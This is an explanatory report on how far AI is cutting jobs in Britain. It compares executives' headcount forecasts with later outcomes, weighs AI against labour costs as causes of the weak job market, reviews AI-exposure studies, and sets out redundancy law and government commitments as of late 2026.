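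Neither rise would bring the CIPD's figure close to 52%. Company size accounts for part of the gap, since 26% of large private employers expected cuts in the 2025 survey, compared with 17% of private employers overall. But 26% is only half of Deloitte's figure. The year between the surveys may explain some of the rest. The respondents' jobs may also contribute, because a finance chief under pressure to save money may expect savings from AI that the personnel department has not yet heard about.

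### Whether Britain is unusual

British executives expected AI to lower employment by 1.4%, and American executives expected a 1.2% reduction. German and Australian executives expected smaller effects, and Yotzov and colleagues suggest that more regulated labour markets may explain this. In Australia, 16% of firms expected AI to reduce employment and the same share expected an increase.

Britain and the United States differ more in expected sales. American executives expected sales per employee to rise by 2.3% and their workforce to shrink by 1.2%, which implies about 1.1% more sales, roughly twice the British figure. They expected to use about half of AI's productivity gain to grow.

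Another American survey suggests that company size matters more than country. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives, found little sign that AI would lower total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected it to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest gains. The paper also found relative demand for skilled technical staff rising and routine clerical work declining. In Britain, the CIPD's respondents also thought clerical jobs were among the most likely to go.

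A panel of big American companies might therefore have given an answer like Deloitte's, even though total US employment was hardly expected to change. But few executives anywhere seem to expect AI to add staff at their own companies. *Only 5% of leaders expect AI to hike headcount* (Tilo, 2026) reported in November on a survey in which only one leader in 20 expected AI to increase headcount over the next two years.

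### How well executives predict their own hiring

Executives are fairly good at predicting which companies will grow, but they exaggerate the differences. Once a quarter, the British and American panels collect executives' forecasts of their firms' sales and employment growth over the next 12 months, and researchers compare these with what happened a year later. Across 40,717 employment forecasts, the slope of actual growth on forecast growth was 0.47. If one firm expected to grow by 5% and another to shrink by 5%, the gap between their actual growth rates averaged 4.7 points instead of ten. The slope for sales was 0.49.

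Yotzov and colleagues describe the forecasts as accurate, and they are right that the forecasts contain a lot of information. The slope would be zero if executives were guessing and one if their forecasts were perfect. But the graphs make the relationship look tighter than it is for a single company, because each dot is an average of many firms whose individual errors partly cancel out.

The slope of 0.47 describes differences between firms, so multiplying the expected 1.4% fall by it doesn't show that AI will cut employment by about 0.7%. The slope would be the same if every executive's forecast were two points too low. Rounded or careless forecasts also lower the slope, even if the executives are right on average.

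In a second check, the panels' answers rose and fell with official statistics over about ten years, including through the pandemic. However, the researchers first adjusted the survey figures to have the same average and spread as the official ones, so the comparison shows that executives report upturns and downturns at the right time, but not whether they tend to overstate them.

Both checks concern total employment, which a finance chief can look up at the end of the year. AI's effect on employment is harder to forecast, and the forecast is harder to check, because nobody can observe how many people the company would have employed without AI. Even after the year is over, the finance chief can only estimate the effect.

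### What became of the 2025 forecasts

So far, employers have reported far fewer AI job cuts than they forecast. In autumn 2025, 17% of employers surveyed by the CIPD expected AI job cuts within a year. Near the end of that year, about 2.3% of businesses with ten or more employees had reported any, based on ONS figures. Among large private employers, 26% expected cuts, and the ONS's June figures suggest that at most about 3.4% had made them by then, with around four months of the forecast year left.

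The two surveys covered different employers and used different questions. The CIPD's survey includes banks and the public sector, which the ONS leaves out, and 20% of public-sector employers expected cuts. The result also depends on what counts as a cut. About 10% of businesses told the ONS in June that they were automating or replacing roles with AI, which is much closer to 17%. Personnel managers who forecast a smaller workforce may have been thinking of those roles and not counting new staff elsewhere in the organisation.

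BSI's 54% suggests the opposite, although it comes from a much looser question put to business leaders in nine countries. The ONS comparison is rough, but differences in coverage cannot easily explain such a wide gap, so many of the cuts forecast in 2025 probably came late or not at all.

The Decision Maker Panel offers a fairer test, because it asks similar executives about the past and the future, but its forecasts run until 2028. In early 2025 its executives expected AI to lower employment by 0.8% over three years. At an even pace, the fall would have reached about 0.2% by the following winter, when they reported that AI had lowered employment by 0.14% over the previous three years. Even if that whole fall came after the forecast, it was slightly smaller than expected at an even pace. By that winter the executives had also nearly doubled their forecast for the next three years.

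Productivity also seems to be rising more slowly than executives expected. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, quotes the Bank of England's November report, in which firms on the panel estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.5% over the past three years, up from an estimate of just under 0.3% the previous winter. The executives' forecast of 1.9% over three years implies about 0.6% a year, so an increase of 0.2 points in most of a year is less than half the expected pace. However, the executives may not have expected an even pace, and many technologies start slowly.

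In a summary quoted by Heaton, the Bank says there is only evidence of a "modest AI-driven rise" in productivity growth so far. This matters for the headcount forecasts because a company can't do the same work with fewer people until each of them produces more.

### Forecasts without a plan

One reason expected cuts arrive late may be that few companies have worked out how to make them. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, found that only about one employer in ten had fully built AI into its workforce planning (Hines, 2026, *Just 1 in 10 employers factor AI's impact into workforce plans*). Most had not included its effects in their financial plans either.

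CFOs see the staff budget, but if most budgets don't yet allow for AI, a CFO who forecasts a cut is often giving an opinion about where the company is heading rather than reporting a budgeted figure. The study wasn't specifically about Britain, and a company can have a plan for its call centre without having one for its whole workforce. But it seems unlikely that 52% of large companies all had detailed plans for AI job cuts when so few had finished planning for AI.

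A finance chief can cut staff without a plan by reducing each department's staff budget by 2% and telling managers to use AI to cope. This would quickly make the forecast come true, whether or not the software saved any time.

### Why the record may mislead

The record mostly reflects older, weaker AI. The three years that executives looked back on in winter 2025–26 began around the release of ChatGPT. AI improved rapidly during 2026, especially at doing long tasks without help, so an employer that found it disappointing in 2024 might get very different results now. Forecasters who scale down every prediction because earlier ones were too high could fail to anticipate when AI becomes good enough to make the expected cuts possible.

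Companies are also using AI more. On the British panel, the share of firms using any AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter. The share of executives who never used it fell from 45% to 25%, and executives' average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. If deep integration leads to cuts, and doesn't just appeal to employers already planning them, more of the CIPD's employers will come to resemble the group in which 44% expect a reduction.

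A forecast can look wrong after a year when the cuts are only taking longer than expected. If a company expects AI to remove 3% of its posts in 12 months but the cuts are spread evenly over three years, it will have removed only 1% after the first year. Its forecast will then seem three times too high, although the whole cut eventually happens. Such delays are likely at companies that rely on attrition.

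But there are also good reasons to think executives expect too much. Someone who uses AI for an hour or two a week will be impressed by how quickly it writes a report, but won't discover how often somebody in accounts has to correct it. Most of the evidence executives had in 2025 came from their own companies, where nine in ten saw no effect on employment, yet their forecasts grew. They must have been relying on something else, such as the technology's progress, which is a sound reason to change a forecast, or what they heard from other executives and in suppliers' sales pitches, which are a poor reason.

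Unexpected changes in demand could also make the headcount forecasts wrong. In July 2026 the Bank of England projected second-quarter growth of 0.3%, but the British economy grew by 0.5%. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) raised the third-quarter estimate from 0.1% to 0.7%. If professional forecasters can be that wrong within a few months, a CFO can easily misjudge next year's orders, and a company with more orders than it expected may keep staff that AI was supposed to replace. The same report forecasts that growth will slow again in 2027, which would push headcount down for reasons unrelated to AI.

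Even accurate forecasts from existing companies would not give the total effect on jobs. Yotzov and colleagues estimate that the expected cuts would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, but they point out that their survey leaves out companies that don't exist yet. It also leaves out jobs created when higher profits, higher wages or lower prices give people more to spend. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, similarly argues that the long-run effect depends on the balance between the jobs AI displaces and its other effects, which may take different lengths of time to appear.

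Deloitte could test its forecast by asking the same 66 CFOs in autumn 2027 whether AI had reduced their headcount, and by how much. It would need to track the individual companies, because the respondents change each quarter.

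## How much of Britain's weak job market is due to AI

The CFOs Deloitte surveyed gave their forecasts when jobs were already hard to find, especially for young people. An article in The Straits Times attributed this to both AI and high employment costs. Firms were growing with fewer staff, a pattern known as jobless growth, so long-term unemployment was rising and youth joblessness was at its highest in over a decade. Bloomberg's reporters called this "an anomaly in an economy that is whizzing past European peers".

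Output grew by 0.5% in the second quarter of 2026 and, by the Bank of England's estimate, 0.7% in the third. Whether employment also grew depends on which count of workers one uses. The House of Commons Library, parliament's research service, reports three such counts.

| Measure | Latest figure | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Employees on payrolls, July to September 2026 | about 30.2 million | −90,000 |
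| People in work (household survey), July to September 2026 | 34.62 million | +427,000 |
| Jobs (mostly from business surveys), June 2026 | 36.7 million | +61,000 |

The payroll figure comes from tax records, which cover every employee, and the ONS considers it the most reliable measure of employee numbers. The household survey had so few replies in 2023 that the ONS stopped publishing its detailed results for a few months. Since then the ONS has got more employed people to respond, which makes employment seem to grow faster than it has. So Bloomberg's description is accurate by the most reliable measure, though a fall of 90,000 in a year is only 0.3% of employees.

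Unemployment fell from a peak of 5.3% in the winter (Learning and Work Institute, *Labour market briefing June 2026*, 2026) to 4.6% in July to September. In June the British Chambers of Commerce had expected a rate of 5.2% by the end of the year (Xinhua, *Britain's unemployment rate stands at 4.9 pct in February-April*, 2026). The ONS warned that some of the latest fall may come from changes in the sample, because the people leaving the survey were more likely to be unemployed than those joining it (EconoTimes, *UK Unemployment Falls to 4.6% as Pay Growth Slows in July-September*, 2026).

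Vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October, their lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). With 1.68 million people unemployed, there were about 2.4 jobseekers for each vacancy. The ratio was 2.5 a year earlier, according to the Work Foundation's *The UK jobs market is losing momentum*. Jobs were therefore about as hard to find as a year before, even though fewer people were looking.

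### Young people and the long-term unemployed

Bloomberg was right about youth unemployment. City AM's *Unemployment back up as UK job vacancies fall* put it at 16.2% in early 2026, while the Work Foundation's *Youth unemployment rises to highest level in more than a decade* (2026) gave 14.7%, from the same month's release. The first figure probably covers people aged 16 to 24 and the second those aged 18 to 24. The Resolution Foundation pointed out in London Loves Business' *Youth unemployment hits decade high as overall jobless rate rises under Labour* that Britain's rate rose above the European Union's average at the end of 2025, for the first time since records began in 2000.

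A wider count includes young people who have stopped looking for work. Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026) reports that 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 were outside work, education and training, compared with 981,000 in April to June.

Long-term unemployment was also high. Laleye (2026), in *Rachel Reeves under fire as long-term unemployment hits 10-year high*, reported in May that 474,000 people had been out of work for over a year, the most since January 2016. They had become unemployed by spring 2025, when only about a fifth of British businesses used AI, most of them lightly. AI therefore probably caused few of them to lose their last job, though it may since have reduced the openings they could apply for.

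Long-term unemployment isn't mainly a problem of the young, either. In the spring, 22.7% of young jobseekers had been looking for more than a year, according to FE News. Among jobseekers of all ages, the share was 25.5% the previous autumn.

### Dearer staff

The main explanation other than AI is the cost of employing people. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax that companies pay on top of wages, from 13.8% to 15%, and began charging it on pay above £5,000 a year instead of £9,100. Deloitte called this the largest corporate tax rise in 30 years. The government also raised the minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over that month, from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour.

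Together, the two changes raised the cost of employing low-paid staff far more than the cost of employing well-paid staff. The table shows wages plus National Insurance for three employees aged 21 or over. It leaves out pensions and the allowance that exempts the smallest employers from some of the tax.

| Employee | Yearly cost before April 2025 | Yearly cost after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, 20 hours a week | £12,300 | £13,900 | 12.8% |
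| Minimum wage, 37.5 hours a week | £24,100 | £26,600 | 10.4% |
| Salary of £50,000, no pay rise | £55,600 | £56,800 | 2.0% |

The job losses have mostly come where this table would lead one to expect. Vigar (2026) reports in *Labour Market Briefing* that retail and hospitality, which employ many low-paid part-timers, lost 140,000 jobs in a year. That is more than the whole fall in payrolls, so if the two figures count jobs in the same way, the rest of the economy gained about 50,000 employees. Xinhua's *Britain's unemployment rate at 4.9 pct in May-July* (2026) reports that Liz McKeown of the ONS also singled out these two sectors in September.

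Many people get their first job in a shop, bar or restaurant, so job losses there can raise youth unemployment even if AI plays no part. Employers pay no National Insurance on most staff under 21, so for the youngest workers the minimum wage probably matters more than this tax. The minimum wage for those aged 18 to 20 rose by 16% in April 2025, to £10 an hour.

The pattern by firm size also points towards labour costs. The ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published six days after Deloitte's survey, says the latest fall in vacancies came mainly from smaller firms, which continued to mention labour costs as a reason for not recruiting. Small firms use AI less than large ones, so if AI were the main reason for the fall, large firms should have cut back the most.

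### What the timing rules out

Other things also discouraged employers from hiring. The Bank of England raised its interest rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. In late 2025, worries about the coming Budget seem to have delayed recruitment. LBC's *Young people bearing the brunt as jobless rate hits 5.1%* reported that payrolls fell by a provisional 38,000 that November, the largest monthly drop for five years. The US–Iran conflict then brought an energy shock in 2026. *UK unemployment rises to 5% and wage growth slows* (Sledge, 2026) notes that the figures for January to March include the first month of the conflict.

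Each of these explanations has trouble with some part of the record.

| Possible cause | When it began | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | December 2021 | Payrolls still falling in 2026, well after rates had started to come down |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT's release in November 2022, with much wider business use from 2025 | Heavy job losses in shops, hotels and restaurants |
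| Payroll tax and minimum wage | Announced in October 2024, in force from April 2025 | Vacancies falling since 2022 |
| Worry about the Budget | Autumn 2025 | Vacancies still falling a year later |
| Energy shock | About March 2026 | Unemployment peaking the winter before |

Labour costs are the explanation that best fits the payroll figures. In September 2026 the ONS said that the number of employees had generally been falling for two years, so the fall began at about the time of the October 2024 Budget. Companies can stop hiring as soon as they hear of a tax rise, so the number could have started falling before the rise took effect in April 2025.

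But the losses also fell heavily on the young, as many people expect with AI. City AM quotes the economist Martin Beck, who compared payrolls in the spring of 2026 with those in October 2024. The number of employees under 35 fell by 296,000, while the number of older employees rose by 18,000. Either cause would produce a gap like this, because young people hold many of the minimum-wage jobs and many of the junior office jobs. Beck would need to split the 296,000 by occupation to tell the two causes apart.

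Weak demand is harder to date. In its *Labour market briefing February 2026* (2026), the Learning and Work Institute blamed low growth along with rising employer costs. Growth then picked up, and unemployment fell a few months later. That is roughly what one would expect if weak demand had caused some of the winter's unemployment, since employers tend not to recruit until they are sure of new orders.

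### When two causes remove the same job

Higher labour costs make AI more worth buying, so the two explanations for the weak job market partly overlap. Suppose a hotel can pay £25,500 a year for an AI system that does the work of one full-time receptionist on the minimum wage. Before April 2025 the receptionist cost £24,100 a year, so the hotel would have lost money by switching. Afterwards the receptionist costs £26,600, so switching saves £1,100 a year.

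If the hotel then leaves the post empty, AI would have removed the job, since without the system somebody would still have to sit at the desk, but it would be equally true that the tax and the minimum wage removed it. Each cause was necessary, so an economist who attributes to each the jobs that would have survived without it will count this job twice. The hotel could truthfully answer yes both to a survey that asks only about AI and to one that asks only about labour costs.

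If the system's price falls to £23,000 two years later, the hotel would have bought it by then even at the old cost of staff, so the rise in labour costs only brought the job loss forward by two years. Many effects of the 2025 tax rise could turn out like this if AI keeps getting cheaper.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of AI and higher labour costs by looking at jobs strongly affected by only one of them. The cost of employing a waiter rose by 10% or more, but AI can't serve tables. The cost of employing a software developer on £50,000 rose by only 2%, but AI can now write a lot of code. A fall in the number of waiters is therefore good evidence about labour costs, and a fall in the number of developers is better evidence about AI, unless something else hit technology companies at the same time.

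### How exposure studies work

Exposure studies apply this idea to the whole economy. Researchers first score each occupation for its AI exposure. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes three sources for the scores: expert surveys, patents, and AI models' own ratings. In one widely used set, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues count a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. A firm's score is the average for the jobs its staff do.

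Next, the researchers compare employment before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The estimated effect is

(change at highly exposed firms) − (change at less exposed firms)

If the highly exposed firms shrink by 1% while the others grow by 3%, the estimate is −4 percentage points. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. Researchers also check that the two groups were moving in parallel before 2022, because AI can't have caused a gap that was already widening.

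The −4% is the gap between the two groups of firms, not the share of jobs that AI has destroyed. In this example, the exposed firms lost only 1% of their jobs, and total employment may have grown. The method can find an effect even when no jobs are lost. If the exposed firms turn away 100 graduates and the other firms hire them, the gap between the groups widens by 200 people, although all 100 have work.

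A bigger problem is that exposed firms differ from the others in ways that began to matter around the time ChatGPT came out. Many are in technology, finance and professional services, and some of them hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced sharply higher interest rates. Researchers can allow for some of this by comparing firms within one industry, or junior and senior staff within one firm. But a company made cautious by higher interest rates may also cut junior jobs first, because it is easier to cancel a graduate intake than to dismiss a manager.

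A highly exposed firm might not use AI at all. *AI and jobs* concludes that exposure alone isn't enough to predict what will happen to wages or employment in an occupation.

### A British study and its rivals abroad

The best-known British study of AI exposure is *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London. It uses millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles to compare firms with high and low exposure before and after ChatGPT's release. Employment at the highly exposed firms fell by 4.5% relative to the others, and the number of junior positions fell by 5.8%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also states that exposed British firms have slowed hiring, particularly for junior positions.

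The payroll tax can't explain much of this result, since most of the period came before April 2025 and exposed jobs tend to be fairly well paid. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom remain possible explanations. LinkedIn covers office workers much better than cleaners or cooks, so the 4.5% shouldn't be applied to the whole workforce.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If highly exposed firms employed a third of Britain's roughly 24 million private-sector employees, 4.5% of their staff would be 360,000 people. Executives on the Bank of England's panel thought AI had lowered employment by 0.14% over three years, or about 34,000 jobs. Managers may well miss some of AI's effect, but probably not nine-tenths of it. The comparison seems more likely to reflect other troubles at exposed firms, or jobs that moved to less exposed ones.

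American research has found a similar pattern among young workers. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites a Stanford study that used payroll records from ADP and found that employment fell for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. *AI and jobs* puts the fall at 13% for workers aged 22 to 25 and attributes it to companies that adopted AI. But the Stanford researchers compared occupations by exposure and didn't observe which companies had adopted AI.

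Newer studies have made the evidence more mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, published in November 2026, lists studies from that year that found falling employment or hiring among young people in occupations exposed to AI in the United States and Sweden. It also lists studies by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which found no distinct fall in junior hiring or rise in unemployment after language models arrived. Another study found that online job advertisements fell in exposed occupations, but not significantly more steeply for junior posts than for senior ones. That result doesn't fit well with the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners.

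Remote work may account for some of the disagreement. In a 2026 study on the same list, Lambert and Schindler found that the apparent effect of AI became considerably weaker in some settings once they allowed for working from home. Screen-based jobs are exposed to AI, and people can also do them from home. A company whose staff are rarely in the office may hire fewer beginners because nobody is there to train them, or it may hire someone cheaper abroad. An exposure study that ignores remote work will attribute the resulting loss of jobs to AI.

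### Why a Danish study found almost nothing

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, whether they used AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots, and workplaces that encouraged them, did about the same as the rest. The first version of the study, from 2025, ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1%.

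The Danish researchers knew who used AI, so they didn't rely on a score for what AI could do in theory. Companies that happened to be in trouble after 2022 counted as evidence about AI only if they had adopted it. This makes the Danish result more convincing than the British one as an estimate of how chatbots affected their users.

It is less convincing about people who were never hired. A graduate who applied for 50 junior posts and got none has no hours or earnings in an exposed occupation to measure. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots mostly helped with drafting and couldn't finish long tasks alone. Both studies can be roughly right if AI at first made little difference to people in work while some employers became slower to hire.

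Humlum and Vestergaard seem to have changed the emphasis of their study. It first circulated as *Large language models, small labor market effects*, but the version revised in March 2026 is titled *Still waters, rapid currents*, according to the reference list of *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026).

Freelance work offers a cleaner test, because clients can stop buying it at once and British payroll taxes aren't a factor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the number of writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. But in another study, demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. AI can reduce demand for some kinds of work quickly, though an employer with salaried writers would probably respond more slowly.

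### Whether companies blame AI for other cuts

Some economists suspect that companies blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons, a practice critics call AI washing. A company may prefer blaming AI to telling investors that it has lost customers or hired too many people. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, made this argument in January 2026. It noted that American employers had blamed AI for under 5% of the job cuts they announced in the first 11 months of 2025, so AI's share was small even if they were right every time.

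The firm also proposed testing whether output per worker is growing faster, as it should be if AI were replacing workers on a large scale. In Britain, output per hour was 0.8% lower in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Deloitte. Output has since grown while payrolls have shrunk, which is more consistent with AI replacing workers, but in November 2026 the Bank of England still saw only a modest contribution from AI. Some British cases also fit the suspicion, such as Barclays, which had cut the same number of jobs in 2023.

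Employers can also understate AI's effect. One who resents the rise in National Insurance has a reason to blame it when asked about hiring, even if new software has made the vacancy unnecessary. This may partly explain why small firms cite labour costs to the ONS.

The main reply to the charge of AI washing is that company announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. Executives on the Bank of England's panel expected AI to reduce staff mostly through less hiring, which companies rarely announce. AI's effect could therefore be larger than announcements suggest, even if some of the most prominent claims are false.

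This is a fair point, but hidden cuts should still reduce the number of vacancies. Between the first quarter of 2026 and the summer, vacancies fell by only 16,000, or about 2%, while more firms adopted AI. The larger fall that followed came mainly from small firms. Big employers could still have dropped junior office posts and advertised more of other jobs, which wouldn't show in a national total. Vacancy figures broken down by both occupation and size of employer would largely show whether this happened.

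The panel's answers imply that AI reduced private-sector jobs by 34,000 over three years, or about 11,000 a year. Total payrolls fell by 90,000 in the latest year while the public sector added about 33,000 people, so private payrolls fell by roughly 120,000. On this rough estimate, AI would account for about a tenth of the private-sector fall. If AI were already removing jobs at the pace executives expect for the next three years, it would account for about 110,000 a year, or nearly all of the fall.

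The lower figure is probably closer for the past year, because many of the losses were in shops and hospitality, and because executives have so far expected bigger effects from AI than they later reported. But that figure is an average. AI could account for a tenth of the overall fall and still be the main reason a graduate can't find a junior office job, since such jobs are a small part of the 24 million.

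## What the law requires and what the government has promised

British redundancy law has no special rules for AI. An insurer that replaces claims handlers with software must follow the same steps as a factory that replaces workers with machines. The steps described here apply in Great Britain as of December 2026. Northern Ireland has its own employment law. The Employment Rights Act 2025 has already doubled one of the penalties, and further changes under the Act take effect in 2027.

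### From the decision to the final payment

The employer must first show that the redundancy is genuine, meaning that the employee's job will no longer exist. HMRC's *Making staff redundant* gives new machinery as an example of a reason, and software that does a clerk's work clearly fits. But if an insurer dismisses five claims handlers, citing AI, and then hires five lower-paid people to do the same work, the redundancies aren't genuine.

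An employer can recruit and make redundancies at the same time if the new job is different enough. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, cites Murphy v Epsom College. The school dismissed its plumber, who wasn't competent to run its new heating system, and hired a heating engineer. The tribunal confirmed that this was a redundancy. By the same reasoning, a company that replaces ten clerks with five AI engineers would probably owe the clerks redundancy pay.

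Acas, the public body that advises on workplace relations, says in *When you must consult* that an employer should consult its staff before selecting anyone for redundancy. They should discuss how to avoid the redundancies or reduce their effects, and try to reach agreement. Agreement isn't required, so a union can argue for retraining or a slower timetable but can't veto the software. The rules are stricter when an employer proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days.

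| Redundancies proposed | Whom the employer must consult | Shortest time before the first dismissal | Notice to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | Each employee, with no set procedure | None set | None |
| 20 to 99 | Union or staff representatives | 30 days | 30 days before the first dismissal |
| 100 or more | Union or staff representatives | 45 days | 45 days before the first dismissal |

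Staff who volunteer for redundancy or move to other roles count towards these totals. An employer that proposes 30 redundancies and offers 15 of the staff other roles must still consult collectively. It must also notify the government on form HR1, and HMRC warns that failing to do so can bring an unlimited fine.

If AI takes over all of a unit's work, every job in it goes. More often, AI takes over part of a team's work and the employer has to choose who leaves. The government guide *Redundancy* lists skills, qualifications, appraisals and disciplinary records among the usual criteria. An employer can't select people for redundancy because of their age, sex, disability, pregnancy, part-time hours or union membership. It might also select on skill with AI, but if it trained mostly younger people to use the tools, older staff could argue that this criterion discriminates against them.

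The employer must also look for other work for the people it selects for redundancy. A claims handler who moves to the complaints team can try the job for four weeks without losing the right to redundancy pay. An employee who turns down a suitable job without good reason may lose that right.

Anyone who still has to leave is entitled to at least a week's notice or, after two years' service, a week for each year of service, up to 12 weeks. People with two years' service also get statutory redundancy pay. For each full year of service, this is half a week's pay below the age of 22, a week's pay from 22 to 40, and a week and a half's pay from 41. The calculation is limited to 20 years' service and weekly pay of £751, so the maximum is £22,530.

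| Employee | Minimum notice | Statutory redundancy pay |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 45, ten years' service, salary £30,000 | 10 weeks | £6,900 |
| Aged 45, ten years' service, salary £60,000 | 10 weeks | £9,000 |
| Aged 23, 18 months' service, salary £30,000 | 1 week | £0 |

The law lets employers make a new recruit redundant with only a week's wages, though they can pay more. This gap in protection matters because junior office jobs are among those AI seems most likely to affect. It will narrow on 1 January 2027, when employees will need six months' service instead of two years to claim unfair dismissal and the cap on compensation will end, according to The Global Recruiter's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026). The 23-year-old could then challenge a careless selection for redundancy. But ACCA reports no plans to shorten the two-year wait for redundancy pay.

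### The price of not consulting

If an employer fails to consult collectively, a tribunal can order it to pay each affected employee a "protective award". The official page *Collective Redundancy* gives the maximum as 180 days' pay for dismissals since 6 April 2026, up from 90 days. The time limit for most tribunal claims rose from three months to six on 1 October, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026).

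For 300 people on £30,000 a year, the maximum award is about £4.4 million. Their wages for the 45 days of consultation come to about £1.1 million. An employer that cared only about those two sums would gain by skipping the consultation if it put the chance of paying the full award below one in four. Before April 2026, the threshold was one in two. The employer would also risk a fine, and HMRC warns that redundancies without consultation are almost certain to be unfair. Both add to the case for obeying the law.

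### Two companies that each lose 300 posts

Two hypothetical companies each have 10,000 staff earning an average of £30,000, and each uses AI to manage with 300 fewer. The first dismisses 300 people at its head office. The second replaces only 700 of the 1,000 people who leave over a year.

| | Dismissals | Attrition |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in headcount | 300 | 300 |
| Collective consultation | At least 45 days | None |
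| Potential redundancies on form HR1 | 300 | 0 |
| Statutory redundancy pay, at 12 weeks' wages each | About £2.1 million | £0 |

The second company has no duty to consult or notify anyone, because it isn't dismissing anyone. Its remaining staff may never learn that AI was the reason jobs were left unfilled. The company has also followed HMRC's guidance, which suggests restricting recruitment to avoid redundancies.

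A count of AI job losses based on HR1 forms would include 300 of these 600 lost posts. The share of actual AI job losses counted this way is probably a third at most, since executives on the Bank of England's panel expected about two-thirds of their AI reductions to come from hiring less.

The forms can also overstate job losses. The first company would have to report 300 potential redundancies even if it later found other jobs for 100 of those people. Financial News' *Potential redundancies rise on month and year in October, ONS indicators show* (2026) notes that some employers file the form for other reasons, such as changes to contracts or pensions. The ONS removes those entries from its series. The series was higher in October 2026 than in the previous month or a year earlier, but it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI.

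Government help also depends on whether a company cuts jobs through dismissal or attrition. The Jobcentre's Rapid Response Service helps people who expect redundancy, or who lost their jobs in the past 13 weeks, to find work and training. A graduate who would have filled one of the second company's vacancies doesn't qualify, because not being hired doesn't count as redundancy.

### A wider trigger from April 2027

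Some large redundancy programmes don't currently require collective consultation either. A bank that cuts 15 people at each of 20 branches makes 300 redundancies, but if each branch counts as a separate establishment, none reaches the threshold of 20 redundancies. The Department for Business and Trade's *Make Work Pay* (2026) proposes a second threshold, based on redundancies across the whole organisation. The CIPD says the change is due in April 2027 and that regulations will set the new threshold.

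The government consulted on two options until 21 May 2026, the closing date given by the law firm Freshfields. One was a single number of redundancies, between 250 and 1,000. The other was a set of tiers based on the organisation's size. The law firm Blake Morgan lists these as 250 redundancies for organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, 500 for those with 2,500 to 9,999, and 750 for larger ones.

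The choice matters a lot for job cuts caused by AI, because software can remove one or two posts at every site at once. If the bank with 20 branches had 10,000 staff, it would have to consult under a single threshold of 250 but not under the tiers. Neither option would affect a company that cuts jobs through attrition.

### The minister's promise

On 12 October 2026, two days before Deloitte published its survey, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said he wouldn't promise to stop change, but that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change" (Narayan, 2026). He didn't define that cost or attach a sum of money or a deadline to the promise.

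Narayan compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. He said early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, so in 1833 it created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. By that standard, the government's promise depends on the institutions and money behind it.

Fookes and Western's *Labour Market* (2026) has the fullest recent list of the government's promises. It consists of a parliamentary question from the Labour MP Catherine Fookes and an answer, dated 30 November, from Andrew Western for the Department for Work and Pensions. The table adds two other government announcements: *Free AI training for all*, from January, and the Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026).

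| Measure | Money or target | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Skills Boost, free AI courses | 10 million workers by 2030 | Open to every adult |
| Local tech jobs, professional courses and graduate traineeships | £27 million | Announced in January |
| TechFirst training, and apprenticeships and AI placements through the Jobs Guarantee | More than 400,000 young people | Under way |
| AI tools to guide young people in Liverpool into work | No figure given | Announced on 20 November |
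| AI Taskforce, led by Narayan | No figure given | Launched in July |
| AI Economics Institute, which studies AI's effects on work and growth | An extra £23 million | Money announced at the Budget |

The largest commitment by number of people is to train ten million, about 29% of everyone in work. Reaching that total between January 2026 and the end of 2030 would take about two million people a year. Western didn't say how many had finished a course. Someone who completes a short introduction to chatbots counts towards a target like this, but may be no better protected if their employer no longer needs their job.

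The measures for young people address the problem more directly, since a placement gives a beginner the experience that a cancelled graduate scheme would have provided. But Western's figure of 400,000 combines training, apprenticeships and placements, so it doesn't show how many young people will get a job.

Several new bodies monitor AI's effect on jobs. The government set up one of them, the AI and the Future of Work Unit, in January to study these effects and advise on when new policies are needed. Markson (2026), in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, reports that the unit's advisers come from business and trade unions, and include Mike Clancy, who leads the union Prospect. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body, welcomed the unit, though one of the institute's directors sits on the unit's advisory panel.

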